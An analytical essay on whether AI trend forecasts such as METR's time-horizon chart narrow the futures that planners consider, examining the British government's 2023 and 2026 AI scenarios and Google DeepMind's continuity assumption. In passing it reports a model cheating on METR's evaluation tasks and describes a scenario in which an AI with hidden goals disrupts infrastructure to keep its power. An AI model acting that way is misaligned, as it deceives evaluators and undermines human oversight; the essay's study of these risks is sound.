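# Does quantitative trend extrapolation narrow the range of AI futures that strategists consider?

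## Trend forecasts, scenarios, and what it means to narrow the range of futures

Trend extrapolation is forecasting by fitting a curve to past measurements and extending it. Forecasters of artificial intelligence apply it mostly to the computing power that goes into AI systems, scores on standard tests (benchmarks), and the length of the tasks the systems can complete. Laboratories and governments increasingly use the resulting charts to plan. Scenario planners instead test a strategy against several contrasting scenarios, each a coherent account of one possible future, usually with no probability attached.

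Critics of trend charts think the charts focus planners on one path, leading them to neglect sudden breaks and unlikely outcomes. Defenders argue that without a chart, most officials would assume that next year will resemble this one, and that the chart makes them take seriously an outcome they would otherwise dismiss. Both claims are about how charts affect people's thinking, so evidence could in principle settle them. But people use "narrowing" to mean at least three different things, and trend forecasting and scenario planning differ less than their advocates suggest.

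### Fitting the line

A trend forecast starts with a metric. The best-known one in AI is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

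METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures an AI system's time horizon. METR pays programmers and other specialists to do a set of tasks, and for most tasks takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. It then runs the AI system on the same tasks, several times each. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the next step, a logistic regression that fits an S-shaped curve to predict the system's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The predicted chance is near 100% for short tasks and near zero for long ones. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

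METR reports that GPT-5 has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, but its odds of success vary widely among tasks near that length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon also does not mean that the system works for two hours.

The forecaster plots the logarithm of each system's horizon against its release date. Anything that grows by a constant percentage forms a straight line on this plot, and the slope of the line gives the doubling time. If the horizon today is H and the doubling time is D months, the horizon after t months is H × 2^(t/D), and the wait until it reaches some longer horizon T is D × log₂(T/H) months. Almost everything contestable about this method is in the choice of metric and the decision to extend the line straight into the future.

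### From twelve hours to a month

*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the British Government Office for Science, reports that the 50% horizon on METR's chart rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. Between these two points, the horizon grew 180-fold, or about 7.5 doublings in 23 months, which is one doubling roughly every 3 months.

METR's longer trend is much slower. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) reports that time horizons have doubled every 7 months since 2019, and may have doubled every 4 months in 2024. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) gives doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025.

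METR published the newest measurement, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20, 2026. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays the results from the news site The Information, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

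A working month is about 167 hours (a 2,000-hour year divided by twelve), so extending the trend from 12 hours to a working month takes 3.8 doublings. Counting from February 2026, the date the trend reaches that length depends on which doubling rate the forecaster picks.

| Doubling time | Source of the rate | 167-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 months | The two British figures | Early 2027 |
| 3.6 months | METR's November 2026 update, via Faisal | Spring 2027 |
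| 4.4 months | ryan_greenblatt's figure for 2025 | July 2027 |
| 7 months | METR's trend since 2019 | Spring 2028 |

The first and last rows are fifteen months apart, though every row is an honest extrapolation of the same kind of data. The work-week result, about 40 hours, falls between the extremes. By autumn 2026, seven to nine months after the starting point, a 3-month doubling time gives 58 to 92 hours and a 7-month doubling time gives 24 to 29. The comparison is rough because METR also added longer and more open-ended tasks to its set in November.

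The fastest rate may be so fast partly because of where the British figures start. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 METR tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises in step with the logarithm of human time, and found that it hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. A system that can do a 3-minute task is already close to doing a 30-minute one, but going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, also a tenfold increase, is much harder. The British series starts at 4 minutes, so nearly 3 of its 7.5 doublings fall in the range where difficulty hardly rises. If the series instead starts from the 110 minutes that METR's original paper gives for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, the rise to 12 hours took 2.7 doublings in ten months, or 3.7 months each, which is close to METR's latest rate.

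### What the error band holds

Forecasters usually draw a band around the trend line, and readers tend to mistake it for the full range of possible outcomes, which is much wider.

The 12-hour figure is for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the figure literally. She attributes the wide interval to a shortage of hard tasks, as the test set has only 19 that would take people longer than 8 hours. METR warns that it cannot measure reliably above 16 hours with this set.

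The uncertainty in this single measurement shifts the projected date of a month-long horizon by more than the choice between the fast and slow rates does. If the true figure was 5.3 hours, the doubling time since March 2024 was 3.6 months and the projected date is August 2027. If it was 66 hours, the doubling time was 2.3 months and the projected date is May 2026, a month before the British report came out. With the 7-month rate, the same two figures give the last weeks of 2028 and November 2026.

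Even so, it mostly reflects how far the estimate might move if METR had drawn other tasks of the same sort, and it treats the human times as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, relaxed that assumption and found that the doubling time moved less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the ordinary spread between one person and another, would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Forecasters can therefore be fairly confident in the slope of the trend, but less confident in the date when AI will reach a given horizon.

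Scoring rules can matter more than sampling. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated on some tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the result as about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure, 71 hours if it dropped those runs, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as success. METR did not consider any of the three robust.

Then there are errors that no band computed from these scores could hold.

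Time horizon may be the wrong metric. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, unlike most work. The November update included tasks that call for judgment, and according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the evaluations that AI systems designed for them useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the chart with data from inside two laboratories. At 80% success, horizons estimated from an index of general capability were 33 times those on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times those on Google's. These ratios show that "167 hours" on the chart may correspond to much less in an office, but not that METR mismeasured its own tasks, because they compare an indirect estimate with a different and messier kind of task. Cotra raises the opposite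 possibility, that the horizon understates what a system can do. Month-long projects often break down into week-long pieces, so a system that handles the pieces reliably might make headway on projects of almost any size.

The choice of curve may also be wrong. METR prefers an exponential because it fits the data through March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve. It rejects the S-shaped logistic curve, which levels off, because it sees no slowing yet. But it concedes that the first half of a logistic curve looks like an exponential, and that small differences in early data lead to wildly different estimates of the ceiling. Past data can therefore support the current growth rate quite strongly but leave the eventual ceiling almost entirely uncertain.

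The trend may also change because of events that past scores do not reflect, such as a war that halts chip shipments, a law, or a laboratory's decision to stop training.

### Assembling the scenarios

Scenario planners start from factors that the forecast band leaves out. The Government Office for Science built its original set of scenarios in 2023 with more than 70 experts. The team first chose five critical uncertainties that were both important and hard to predict: capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics. For each, it defined an axis between two plausible extremes for 2030, which gives 2⁵, or 32, combinations of extremes.

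Many of these combinations make no sense. To remove them, the team used morphological analysis, which tests each outcome on one axis against each outcome on the others. Five axes make ten pairs, and each pair has four combinations of extremes, so there are 40 checks. If the team decided that stalled capability cannot go with universal adoption, for example, that one judgment would rule out eight of the 32 combinations, because the other three axes can still vary. The process left 13 combinations. The experts voted for the five they thought most diverse and informative, and the team wrote those up as narratives.

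For the 2026 edition, the office separated labour displacement from adoption, which made six uncertainties and 64 possible combinations of their extremes, and again wrote five scenarios. It does not estimate likelihoods because, in its view, even the range of possibilities is unknown under deep uncertainty, so more data and calculation will not produce a trustworthy probability.

Scenarios can include events that a fitted trend line cannot, such as a trade war or a loss of control over AI systems. But scenario planners also discard futures, in this case 27 of the original 32, based on what a group of experts finds coherent. They at least leave a record of what they excluded, which others can dispute, whereas a trend forecaster never raises the excluded futures at all.

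### Kahn's surprise-free projection

The worry that a smooth projection keeps people from considering other futures is much older than the AI charts. Herman Kahn, a physicist who worked on nuclear strategy at the RAND Corporation and later co-founded the Hudson Institute, expressed an early version of it. In *The Year 2000*, published in 1967, Kahn and Anthony Wiener extended existing trends into what they called a "surprise-free" projection, a future containing nothing that would astonish someone who held their present theories. They used it to describe a "standard world" and then wrote variations on that world.

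They warned that a third of a century without surprises would itself be very surprising, and they did not offer the surprise-free future as a prediction. A toy calculation shows why it is easily mistaken for one. Suppose that twenty independent shocks could each occur over the period, each with a one in ten chance. The chance that none happens is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, while any particular future with exactly one shock has a probability of 1.35%. The surprise-free future is therefore the most likely single future, but it still has about a seven in eight chance of being wrong. A planner who prepares only for that future has correctly identified the most probable one but is misusing the forecast.

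Kahn's remedy was to keep the projection as a baseline and describe departures from it alongside. Many current proposals for AI follow the same approach, but it is unclear whether planners still pay attention to the variations once they have a baseline.

### Jumps and bends

"Surprise" can refer to two different changes in a trend. A discontinuity is a single jump worth many years of progress at the earlier rate. A change of slope is a lasting rise or fall in the rate. For example, a system might have a one-hour horizon that doubles every year. In the second row of the table below, it makes six years' worth of progress in the first year and then returns to the old rate. In the third row, the doubling time falls from a year to six months and stays there.

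| Horizon in hours | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady trend | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Discontinuity | 1 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
| Change of slope | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |

By the fifth year, the jump and the bend have both reached 32 times the old trend line, but the bend gives people more time to respond. The first annual measurement after the bend is already double what the trend implied, so a forecaster who refits the line then has four years in which to act. The jump comes without warning, because the last measurement before it still fits the old trend. A forecaster can cover a possible bend by drawing several slopes, but this doesn't work for a jump.

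Recent AI progress looks more like a bend in the trend than a jump, at least on the measures people track. METR's doubling time shortened in 2025, but ryan_greenblatt noted that the year had brought no very large jumps. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and cautioned that progress in other kinds of work may have sped up less. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* in November 2026. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities at Anthropic have been advancing at about twice their earlier rate since October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders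 can check little of this.

The evidence they can check leaves some room for a jump. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's Anthropic chart in *dprkay's Shortform*, an informal comment on the forum LessWrong, and found that a jump at the Mythos family of models, followed by a slope 1.63 times steeper, also fit the points quite well. The chart has too few models to rule out either reading.

The choice of scale for the vertical axis is a further difficulty, because it can determine whether a chart shows a discontinuity. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal steps in the way a thermometer does, so "a big leap" may be a product of the scale. In Fithian's result, for example, a move from 3 to 30 minutes is a tenfold increase in time horizon but a small step in difficulty.

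### Three meanings of narrowing

"Range of futures" can mean the outcomes that planners describe, give weight to, or prepare for. A trend forecast might narrow any of these without changing the others. For example, a homeowner who thinks a fire very unlikely may still insure against one, and a ministry can publish five scenarios but fund a response to only one.

If narrowing means that planners describe fewer futures, researchers can test for it by counting the distinct outcomes in planners' documents or workshops. These counts are easy to inflate, because one story with two endings can be counted as two, so someone who does not know which planners saw a trend chart should sort the outcomes.

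To test whether planners put less probability on the extremes, a researcher has to ask them for numbers, such as the chance that the time horizon at the end of 2028 is still under a week and the chance that it exceeds a year. A narrower spread may be justified, because information should move probability away from outcomes that won't happen. It would be harmful if planners were poorly calibrated, so that outcomes they gave a 5% chance happened far more than 5% of the time. Establishing this would take many resolved forecasts, since a single surprise would prove little.

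Narrowing can mean that strategists prepare for fewer contingencies, which would show up in budgets, response plans, legal powers and stockpiles. This kind of narrowing matters most, but it is also the hardest to study. Forecasts aren't randomly assigned to ministries, so their effect is hard to isolate.

All three need a comparison with planners who saw no forecast. Before-and-after studies will mislead, since the agencies that take up AI charts are probably the ones already thinking hardest about AI. A fair test would give the chart to a random half of a group and then ask everyone the same questions. The half without the chart will still have a forecast in mind, often that things will go on much as they are. If they consider a narrower range of futures than the people who saw the chart, the defenders are right, even if the people who saw it consider fewer futures than an ideal planner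 would.

### The critics' argument in four premises

The case against the charts is easier to test in pieces. It needs each of these to be true:

1. Planners rely on trend forecasts.
2. The forecasts shape what planners imagine.
3. What drops out matters.
4. Another method would have kept it.

The evidence is mixed on whether strategists rely on the METR chart. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople endlessly reposting it, and quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calling it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. The British government also cites it. But officials can cite the chart without relying on it, and it can't narrow their plans if they ignore it. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe in a RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, that decision-makers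 have historically underused forecasts. They say this is partly because an official who knows that an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a given action would change that chance.

The claim that forecasts shape imagination is psychological, and it can be directly informed by experiments on anchoring, in which a number people have already seen pulls their later estimates toward it. The direction of the pull depends on the number. Sarma and colleagues warn against anchoring plans on futures that are comfortable and seem probable. But a chart projecting that AI systems will do a month's work by 2027 is hardly comfortable, and it would pull many officials' estimates away from the familiar.

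Whether overlooking a future matters depends on what planners would have done if they had considered it. The omission is harmless if their plan would work in that future anyway, as it may under a robust strategy, which does acceptably well across many futures though it may be best in none, but it can do great harm if the future is severe and preparing for it requires something that takes a long time to build. Sarma and colleagues want monitoring that can "detect discontinuities rather than just extrapolate trends", which makes sense if sudden jumps are the harmful omission. If the common surprise is a change in the trend's slope, frequently refitting the trend line would provide much of the same benefit.

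Critics of trend extrapolation tend to spend the least effort defending the premise that another method would have included the futures a trend forecast left out. To support it, they need cases in which a set of scenarios included an event, a trend forecast made at the same time did not, and someone prepared because of the scenario. Showing that scenario planners could have described the event is not enough, because they could have described anything.

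## The British government's AI 2030 scenarios

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) wants British departments to plan for AI around one shared set of futures, and it has written that set twice. GO-Science wrote the first version, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), in 2023 and published it in April 2025. It replaced that version in June 2026, by which time METR's time horizons had grown from minutes to hours.

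Comparing the two sets shows which futures the planners added, moved or dropped as AI progress sped up. The comparison cannot prove that trend charts caused the changes, but the office explained several of them, and one of its reasons is a forecast.

### Two sets of five

In 2023 the team grouped 27 uncertainties into the five that produced its 32 combinations. Experts chose the final five scenarios by vote. The team worked fast because the scenarios had to feed into the government's AI Safety Summit that November, and it warned that it might have missed some evidence. GO-Science finished the research for a companion paper on the risks of advanced AI in September 2023, a year and a half before METR introduced the time horizon. The first set of scenarios therefore predates METR's chart, but the report includes other trend charts, which show the growth in computing power and model size.

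The five scenarios differ a lot. In "AI Disappoints", progress is slow and investors leave. In "AI Disrupts the Workforce", technology firms sell narrow but capable systems that replace workers. In "AI 'Wild West'", there are many moderately capable systems and a wave of fraud. In "Unpredictable Advanced AI", a group of open source developers surprises everyone with autonomous agents. In "Advanced AI on a Knife Edge", a large company launches what it calls artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most cognitive work. It passes the agreed safety checks, but the evaluators aren't sure the results are reliable.

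GO-Science also gave each scenario turning points for 2025, so the scenarios can be partly checked. "AI Disappoints" had an "AI bust" that year, with a brief financial crisis. The bust did not happen, and outside funding for AI companies grew by over 200% in 2025, according to the 2026 report. "AI 'Wild West'" had authoritarian states selling cheap, capable AI services around the world, and in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a system trained for a fraction of what Western competitors spent. A chart of capability over time could not have included that event, because it does not show who builds the systems. But the full scenario came out three months after DeepSeek's release, and neither report describes a department that had prepared for such a release.

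For 2026, the office kept nearly the same uncertainties and scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on all six. It says it used the same method as before, but it describes revising the earlier scenarios and mentions no new shortlist or vote. Four of the five new scenarios have a clear predecessor, so the 2023 vote still largely determines which futures British officials read about.

| 2026 scenario | Capability path | Capability score | Closest 2023 scenario | Its capability score |
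|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Slowdown | 1 | AI Disappoints | 1 |
| Open Frontier | Slowdown | 1 | AI "Wild West" | 3 |
| Augmented Growth | Continuation | 3 | None | – |
| Transformation Economy | Continuation | 3 | AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 |
| Take-Off | Take-off | 5 | Advanced AI on a Knife Edge, merged with Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 and 5 |

The office added Augmented Growth, a benign scenario, for balance. The 2023 team had written no benign futures because it wanted officials to have problems to solve. The new scenario replaced "Unpredictable Advanced AI", which the office merged into Take-Off because it thought the two fast scenarios overlapped.

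"Unpredictable Advanced AI" and "Advanced AI on a Knife Edge" overlapped in capability, but in little else. The first scored 5 for open access, 1 for safety and 2 for use, while the second scored 1, 4 and 5. An official who expects very fast progress now has only one scenario to test a policy against. In that scenario, the leading AI system has hidden goals, the United States controls access to it, and an arms race with China has pushed safety aside. No scenario in the new set combines top capability with AI that people can control.

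The office had changed what its capability scores mean, so comparing the number of scenarios at each score is misleading. The number with the top score fell from two to one, and the number with the lowest score rose from one to two. If faster progress had simply drawn the planners towards fast futures, the number with the top score should have risen.

### The trend as the centre line

In 2023 the capability axis ran from gradually improving AI that answered requests under human oversight to an early AGI that could set its own goals. The 2026 report instead groups the scenarios by rate of progress. Its Annex A defines the three paths as a slowdown, a continuation and a take-off "based on current trends". This makes the trend the central case and every other future a departure from it, much as Kahn treated his surprise-free projection.

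As a result, a scenario's score can change with the trend. The Government Office for Science lowered the capability score of "AI 'Wild West'" from 3 to 1 when it turned that scenario into Open Frontier, explaining that the scenario was now meant to show a slowdown. Even a 1, the lowest score, now means systems substantially more capable than those of 2026, according to the office.

The whole range of AI capability in the scenarios rose between 2023 and 2026, and the middle of the new range is close to the top of the old one. At the top of the 2023 range, a system that its makers called AGI could work on one task for several days or weeks. On the middle path of the 2026 scenarios, AI completes tasks that could take an experienced person a month or longer. The comparison is loose because the first figure is how long the AI works and the second is how long a person would need.

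The office never says which trend "current trends" refers to. The METR figures in its introduction imply a doubling about every three months, but its annex on the evidence gives about seven months. Starting from 12 hours, the horizon would reach about seven and a half working months by January 2030 at the annex's rate, and about 220 working years at the introduction's rate. The larger figure is not a literal forecast, but the gap shows that "continuation" could mean very different rates of progress.

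The office does caution that METR's data is one of many sources and covers structured work such as software engineering better than messier tasks. It also says that the higher-capability scenarios are not a simple extrapolation from any single benchmark.

The dates in the scenarios support that denial. Even at the seven-month rate, the trend line reaches month-long tasks in spring 2028, whereas the office's middle path has AI doing such work in 2029 or 2030. A delay is reasonable, since succeeding half the time on a benchmark is easier than doing a month of someone's job. But the office doesn't show how it arrived at its dates. Nobody outside the team can rework a date that came from expert judgment the way anyone can redo METR's extrapolation with a different doubling time.

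The caveat also applies only to METR. In the scenarios with high adoption and heavy job losses, the office assumes that the total computing power of AI chips will keep growing exponentially, that training efficiency will keep improving at its historical pace, and that AI will become much cheaper than hiring a person. These scenarios therefore combine trend extrapolation with judgment, so the exercise doesn't fit well into a division between forecasters who extrapolate trends and planners who imagine scenarios.

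### Take-Off in 2029

In Take-Off, the fastest scenario, AI automates the research that improves AI, and from 2029 the leading systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Five months after the office published the scenario, the AI Futures Project estimated in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

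If those odds are roughly right, there is a substantial chance that AI will progress faster than in any of the British scenarios. The forecast may well be too aggressive, and the office could not have read it in June. But the office wants its scenarios to stretch officials' thinking, so a faster scenario only has to be plausible to be worth including.

The difference in dates matters for anything slow to build. A department that began a two-year programme when the report came out would finish it in June 2028, six months before Take-Off begins but six months after the forecast period ends. The office places the worst outcomes of Take-Off, such as AI systems disrupting national infrastructure to keep their power, in its outlook for the decade to 2040, but some of them could arrive by 2030 if AI passed the experts in 2027.

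An official could fix this by moving the date in the narrative and rerunning the test, and the office encourages departments to adapt its scenarios. But the official would first need a reason to try an earlier date, which here comes from a forecast. At the fast end of the range, this case therefore supports defenders of trend extrapolation, because planners who read only the scenarios would consider a narrower range of dates than planners who also read the forecast.

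### A slowdown after 2028

In both slow scenarios, AI progress continues for more than two years before slowing after 2028. In Slow Burn, it slows because of limited computing power, the limits of current model designs and a lack of good data for specialised work. In Open Frontier, it slows because a geopolitical conflict disrupts the supply of chips. AI companies' valuations also fall in 2028 in both scenarios. The 2023 scenarios had a crash in 2025, so in each set the crash comes about two years after the scenarios were written.

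Neither scenario covers a stall in 2026 or 2027, though the office had reasons to consider one. Its evidence annex warns that progress may slow if growth in computing power slows, and that public human-written text may run out before 2030. Annex A describes the slow path without giving a year for the slowdown, so a department that used only that annex could assume an earlier date. More people are likely to read the narratives, which don't prompt readers to consider an earlier slowdown.

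The Government Office for Science replaced "AI Disappoints" with Slow Burn because it considered AI "unlikely to conclusively disappoint" and wanted the scenario to show this more clearly. That is a judgment of likelihood, although the report excludes estimates of likelihood from its scope. Scenario planners usually say that their method keeps unlikely outcomes under consideration, but here a belief about what was probable helped remove one from the set. Critics attribute this kind of narrowing to trend forecasts. The office does not say that it based its belief on a chart, but its main evidence of rapid progress is measurements over time.

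The belief has held up so far. In METR's November 2026 results, recent systems can do tasks that take people about a working week, and this time horizon is still doubling every few months. That nearly rules out a stall in 2026, but not one in 2027 or 2028.

Those results also suggest that the slow path may end below the level its own dates imply. By 2030, according to Annex A, AI on this path completes software and similar tasks that would take an experienced person days. The best systems had reached that length on METR's tasks by November 2026. If that length keeps doubling every seven months until the end of 2028, when the office's slowdown begins, it will reach about two working months. But the office may mean that AI in 2030 does days of work dependably, which is a much higher bar than METR's 50% success rate.

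Other scenario planners included a stall in AI progress, which the British scenarios do not. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) sets out four scenarios for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. These also started from recent trends and expert advice, but they range from stalled to accelerated progress, according to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*. The OECD also credits the paper with contributing to the safety assessment in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired. Four months before the British office published its scenarios, that assessment had therefore drawn on a set that included a stall.

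The two groups were probably not fully independent. The British report lists Hamish Hobbs, of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, among its outside advisers, and the OECD paper's lead author has the same name.

Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, included plateaus in capability among their five scenarios. Their think tank, the Centre for Future Generations, says in *The future of AI* that the scenarios run from a new "AI winter", a long slump in the field, to an intelligence explosion. They used morphological analysis, as the British team did, so the technique does not by itself eliminate an early stall. But they wrote in July 2025, when there was less evidence of acceleration, and the British office may have revised its expectations because of what happened next.

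### Breakthroughs, low adoption and political stops

"Unpredictable Advanced AI" comes closest to a discontinuity among the 2023 scenarios. In it, open source developers combine several narrow systems into autonomous agents that need less computing power and data than the large laboratories' models. The laboratories did not fully anticipate this design and need a few weeks to catch up, long enough for attackers to do serious damage. "Advanced AI on a Knife Edge" also includes a breakthrough in the basic design of models, which sets the leading laboratories on the way to AGI.

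In the 2026 set, fast progress comes from more familiar sources. In Take-Off, AI speeds up its own development, and developers enlarge existing designs, make them more efficient and improve the software around them. This is an extreme change of slope, and officials who track the trend might see it start. The office mentions a change of paradigm mostly as a reason for delay, since AGI may arrive well after 2030 if current designs turn out to have fundamental limits. It discusses sudden breakthroughs in the sections that look ahead to 2040, and in the one for Slow Burn it warns that slower progress could make institutions more likely to be "surprised" later. The 2023 set included a jump before 2030 from an unexpected direction, but none of the main narratives in the 2026 set does.

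Dropping that scenario also removed the combination of the highest possible capability and low use, in which cautious people and organisations avoided unsafe tools. Every 2026 scenario that scores 3 or more for capability scores at least 4 for adoption. Yet the Government Office for Science concedes, in its list of limitations, that very capable AI could coexist with low adoption if access is tight or if laws, culture and organisational habits get in the way. Because none of the five narratives includes this possibility, a department that tests its plans against them will not have to consider it.

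Neither set includes a political decision to stop or sharply limit AI development, although public anger does appear. In Slow Burn, populist parties campaign against AI and some organisations hold back from using it, and in Take-Off there are mass protests. But the office states that all the scenarios assume regulation or "public backlash hasn't prevented this course of action".

Both teams deliberately left out British government policy so that officials could add a proposed policy to each scenario and see what changed. This explains why no scenario includes a British ban, but not why none includes an American or Chinese one. Other governments make many decisions in the 2026 scenarios. Washington brings the leading companies into a public-private partnership, China nationalises its AI sector, and allied countries agree on safety standards. A halt to large training runs in the United States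 would have fitted the rules of the exercise, and it would matter a great deal to Britain, which depends on American systems in several of the scenarios.

METR's chart can't explain this gap, because the 2023 scenarios already lacked a political stop. The idea was familiar by then, since the 2023 report describes the open letter of March 2023 that called for a six-month pause on training the most powerful systems.

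### Three kinds of shock

GO-Science acknowledged in 2023 that its five scenarios could not include every relevant event, and that biases often keep people and organisations from considering unlikely but severe ones. Both reports therefore recommend an extra exercise in which officials add a shock to the scenarios. The officials ask whether the shock would make some scenarios more likely, how it would change conditions in their sector, and what contingency plans would help.

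The 2026 report sorts shocks into three kinds and gives an example of each:

- **A policy that officials expect to work fails.** AI systems might clear the checks that government and laboratories have agreed, but the checks may be inadequate because nobody can evaluate a general system in every use.
- **Something that officials expect to continue stops.** The large technology companies might fall behind the leading edge of AI and fail to catch up.
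- **Something happens that officials do not expect.** The whole world might support the same safety standards for the industry.

The second kind is the right place to test a break in a trend. An official could ask what happens if AI capabilities stop improving in 2027, or if they make several years of progress in one month. For example, a tax authority might plan to have AI agents check most returns by 2029 and stop recruiting human inspectors. If AI progress stalled, it would need inspectors it had not hired, so the exercise might persuade it to keep training some. However, none of the office's own examples is about the pace of AI progress, so a participant would have to raise the subject.

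That was easier with the 2023 report, which supplied ten "wildcards", two for each uncertainty, that the authors considered possible but not likely by 2030. They included a leak of the leading company's models, and an AI system that improves itself until it exceeds all humans at all tasks. Much of the self-improvement wildcard is now part of the Take-Off scenario, so the main set of scenarios has widened in this respect. But the 2026 report has no wildcards section, so officials have to invent their own shocks just after reading five narratives in which AI progress continues until at least 2028.

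The exercise is a sensible remedy if people use it. The report describes in detail only one department's work with the scenarios, and that account does not mention shocks.

### The health department keeps three scenarios

The Department of Health and Social Care adapted the 2026 framework to test its own strategies. It first fixed one of the uncertainties by assuming high AI capability, reasoning that the important question for health and care was how Britain would deploy, govern and profit from advanced AI, not whether such AI would exist. It then reinterpreted access, security, adoption and global cooperation for the health system. Access, for instance, became a question about infrastructure and the dependencies it creates.

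Next it chose Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off as the three most relevant scenarios and dropped both slow ones. It extended the three further into the future and made their conditions more extreme. It compared them on three strategic questions and on their effects on the health and care systems, patients, staff and equity. It also interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI industry, partly to check whether the scenarios were credible and complete.

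The department's planners narrowed the range from five described futures to three and gave no weight to a slowdown. The case study gives relevance as the reason and doesn't mention a forecast or a shortage of time.

A lack of time may still have played a part. Three questions and five areas of impact make eight comparisons per scenario, so keeping all five scenarios would have meant 40 comparisons instead of 24. But this would explain only why the department kept three scenarios, not why it chose these three. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy follow the same capability path. Replacing either with Slow Burn would have given the department a slow, a middle and a fast future for the same amount of work.

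The choice therefore looks more like the result of a belief about where AI is heading. The source of that belief is unclear. Officials may have got it from trend charts, the scenarios themselves or using the AI systems of 2026. The belief also doesn't quite justify dropping the slow scenarios, since AI improves substantially in those too.

Both scenarios contain problems a health service would want to prepare for. In Slow Burn, public opposition deters some uses of AI in healthcare, and many start-ups collapse after the market correction, which could leave hospitals with unsupported software. In Open Frontier, AI systems run cyberattacks lasting weeks, attackers generally outpace defenders, and critical infrastructure is harmed. Staffing is the most serious risk. AI replaces few health workers in either scenario, and there isn't enough time before 2030 to train a doctor. If the department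 counted on AI to fill posts and progress slowed after 2028, it would find out too late to train the people it needed.

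## How AI laboratories plan around trend lines

The British health department dropped two scenarios of slow AI progress from its planning with little explanation. Google DeepMind's safety researchers also set aside a scenario in which general AI capability leaps suddenly, but they explained why at length.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out how Google DeepMind plans to avoid severe harm from AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults at most non-physical tasks. Their plan rests on five assumptions. They expect today's way of building AI to stay dominant and see no reason for progress to stop at human level. They find it plausible that such systems will arrive by 2030, and that AI will speed up its own development. The fifth assumption, "approximate continuity", is that general capabilities rise fairly smoothly with computing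 power, data and research effort, without large jumps relative to those inputs.

Shah and colleagues allow for sudden improvements, provided that these improvements are rare, are confined to narrow skills, and do not take a system from incapable to reliable in one step.

Assuming continuity saves the team a great deal of work, because it can prepare for capabilities that could plausibly appear over the next few rounds of scaling and defer anything stronger. The team writes that continuity makes it "acceptable to rely on extrapolations of trends in AI capabilities". This deliberately narrows the range of futures it prepares for. The team argues that the less predictable progress is, the wider the safety margins have to be, and that a company that expected anything at any moment could not afford adequate protection.

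If the assumption failed, the plan would lose its main way of finding mistakes. The team intends to test safeguards on current systems, find out what goes wrong, and fix it before the next generation. After a large jump in capability, the team would be relying on safeguards tested only on much weaker systems.

### The evidence for continuity

Shah and colleagues first note that large jumps have historically been rare in technologies that many people are working to improve. For AI, they cite work showing that scores on broad benchmarks are predictable across a tenfold increase in computing power, with errors of up to 20 percentage points. In another study, researchers predicted a system's average error on 17 tasks to within one point, using a twentieth of that system's computing power.

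Performance on single tasks improves less steadily. The team searched for cases in which a system went from guessing to more than 90% correct and found only a few, including GPT-3 on a set of maths word problems and GPT-4 on a test meant to trip up language models. Both jumps followed a roughly tenfold increase in training compute, so testing intermediate-sized models might have given some warning.

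This is decent evidence against a leap in everything at once, but weaker evidence that planners can see a particular danger coming. The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, so a tenfold increase takes about 20 months. If the forecast that far ahead is 60%, the actual result could be 40% or 80%, which is a big difference for a skill such as hacking.

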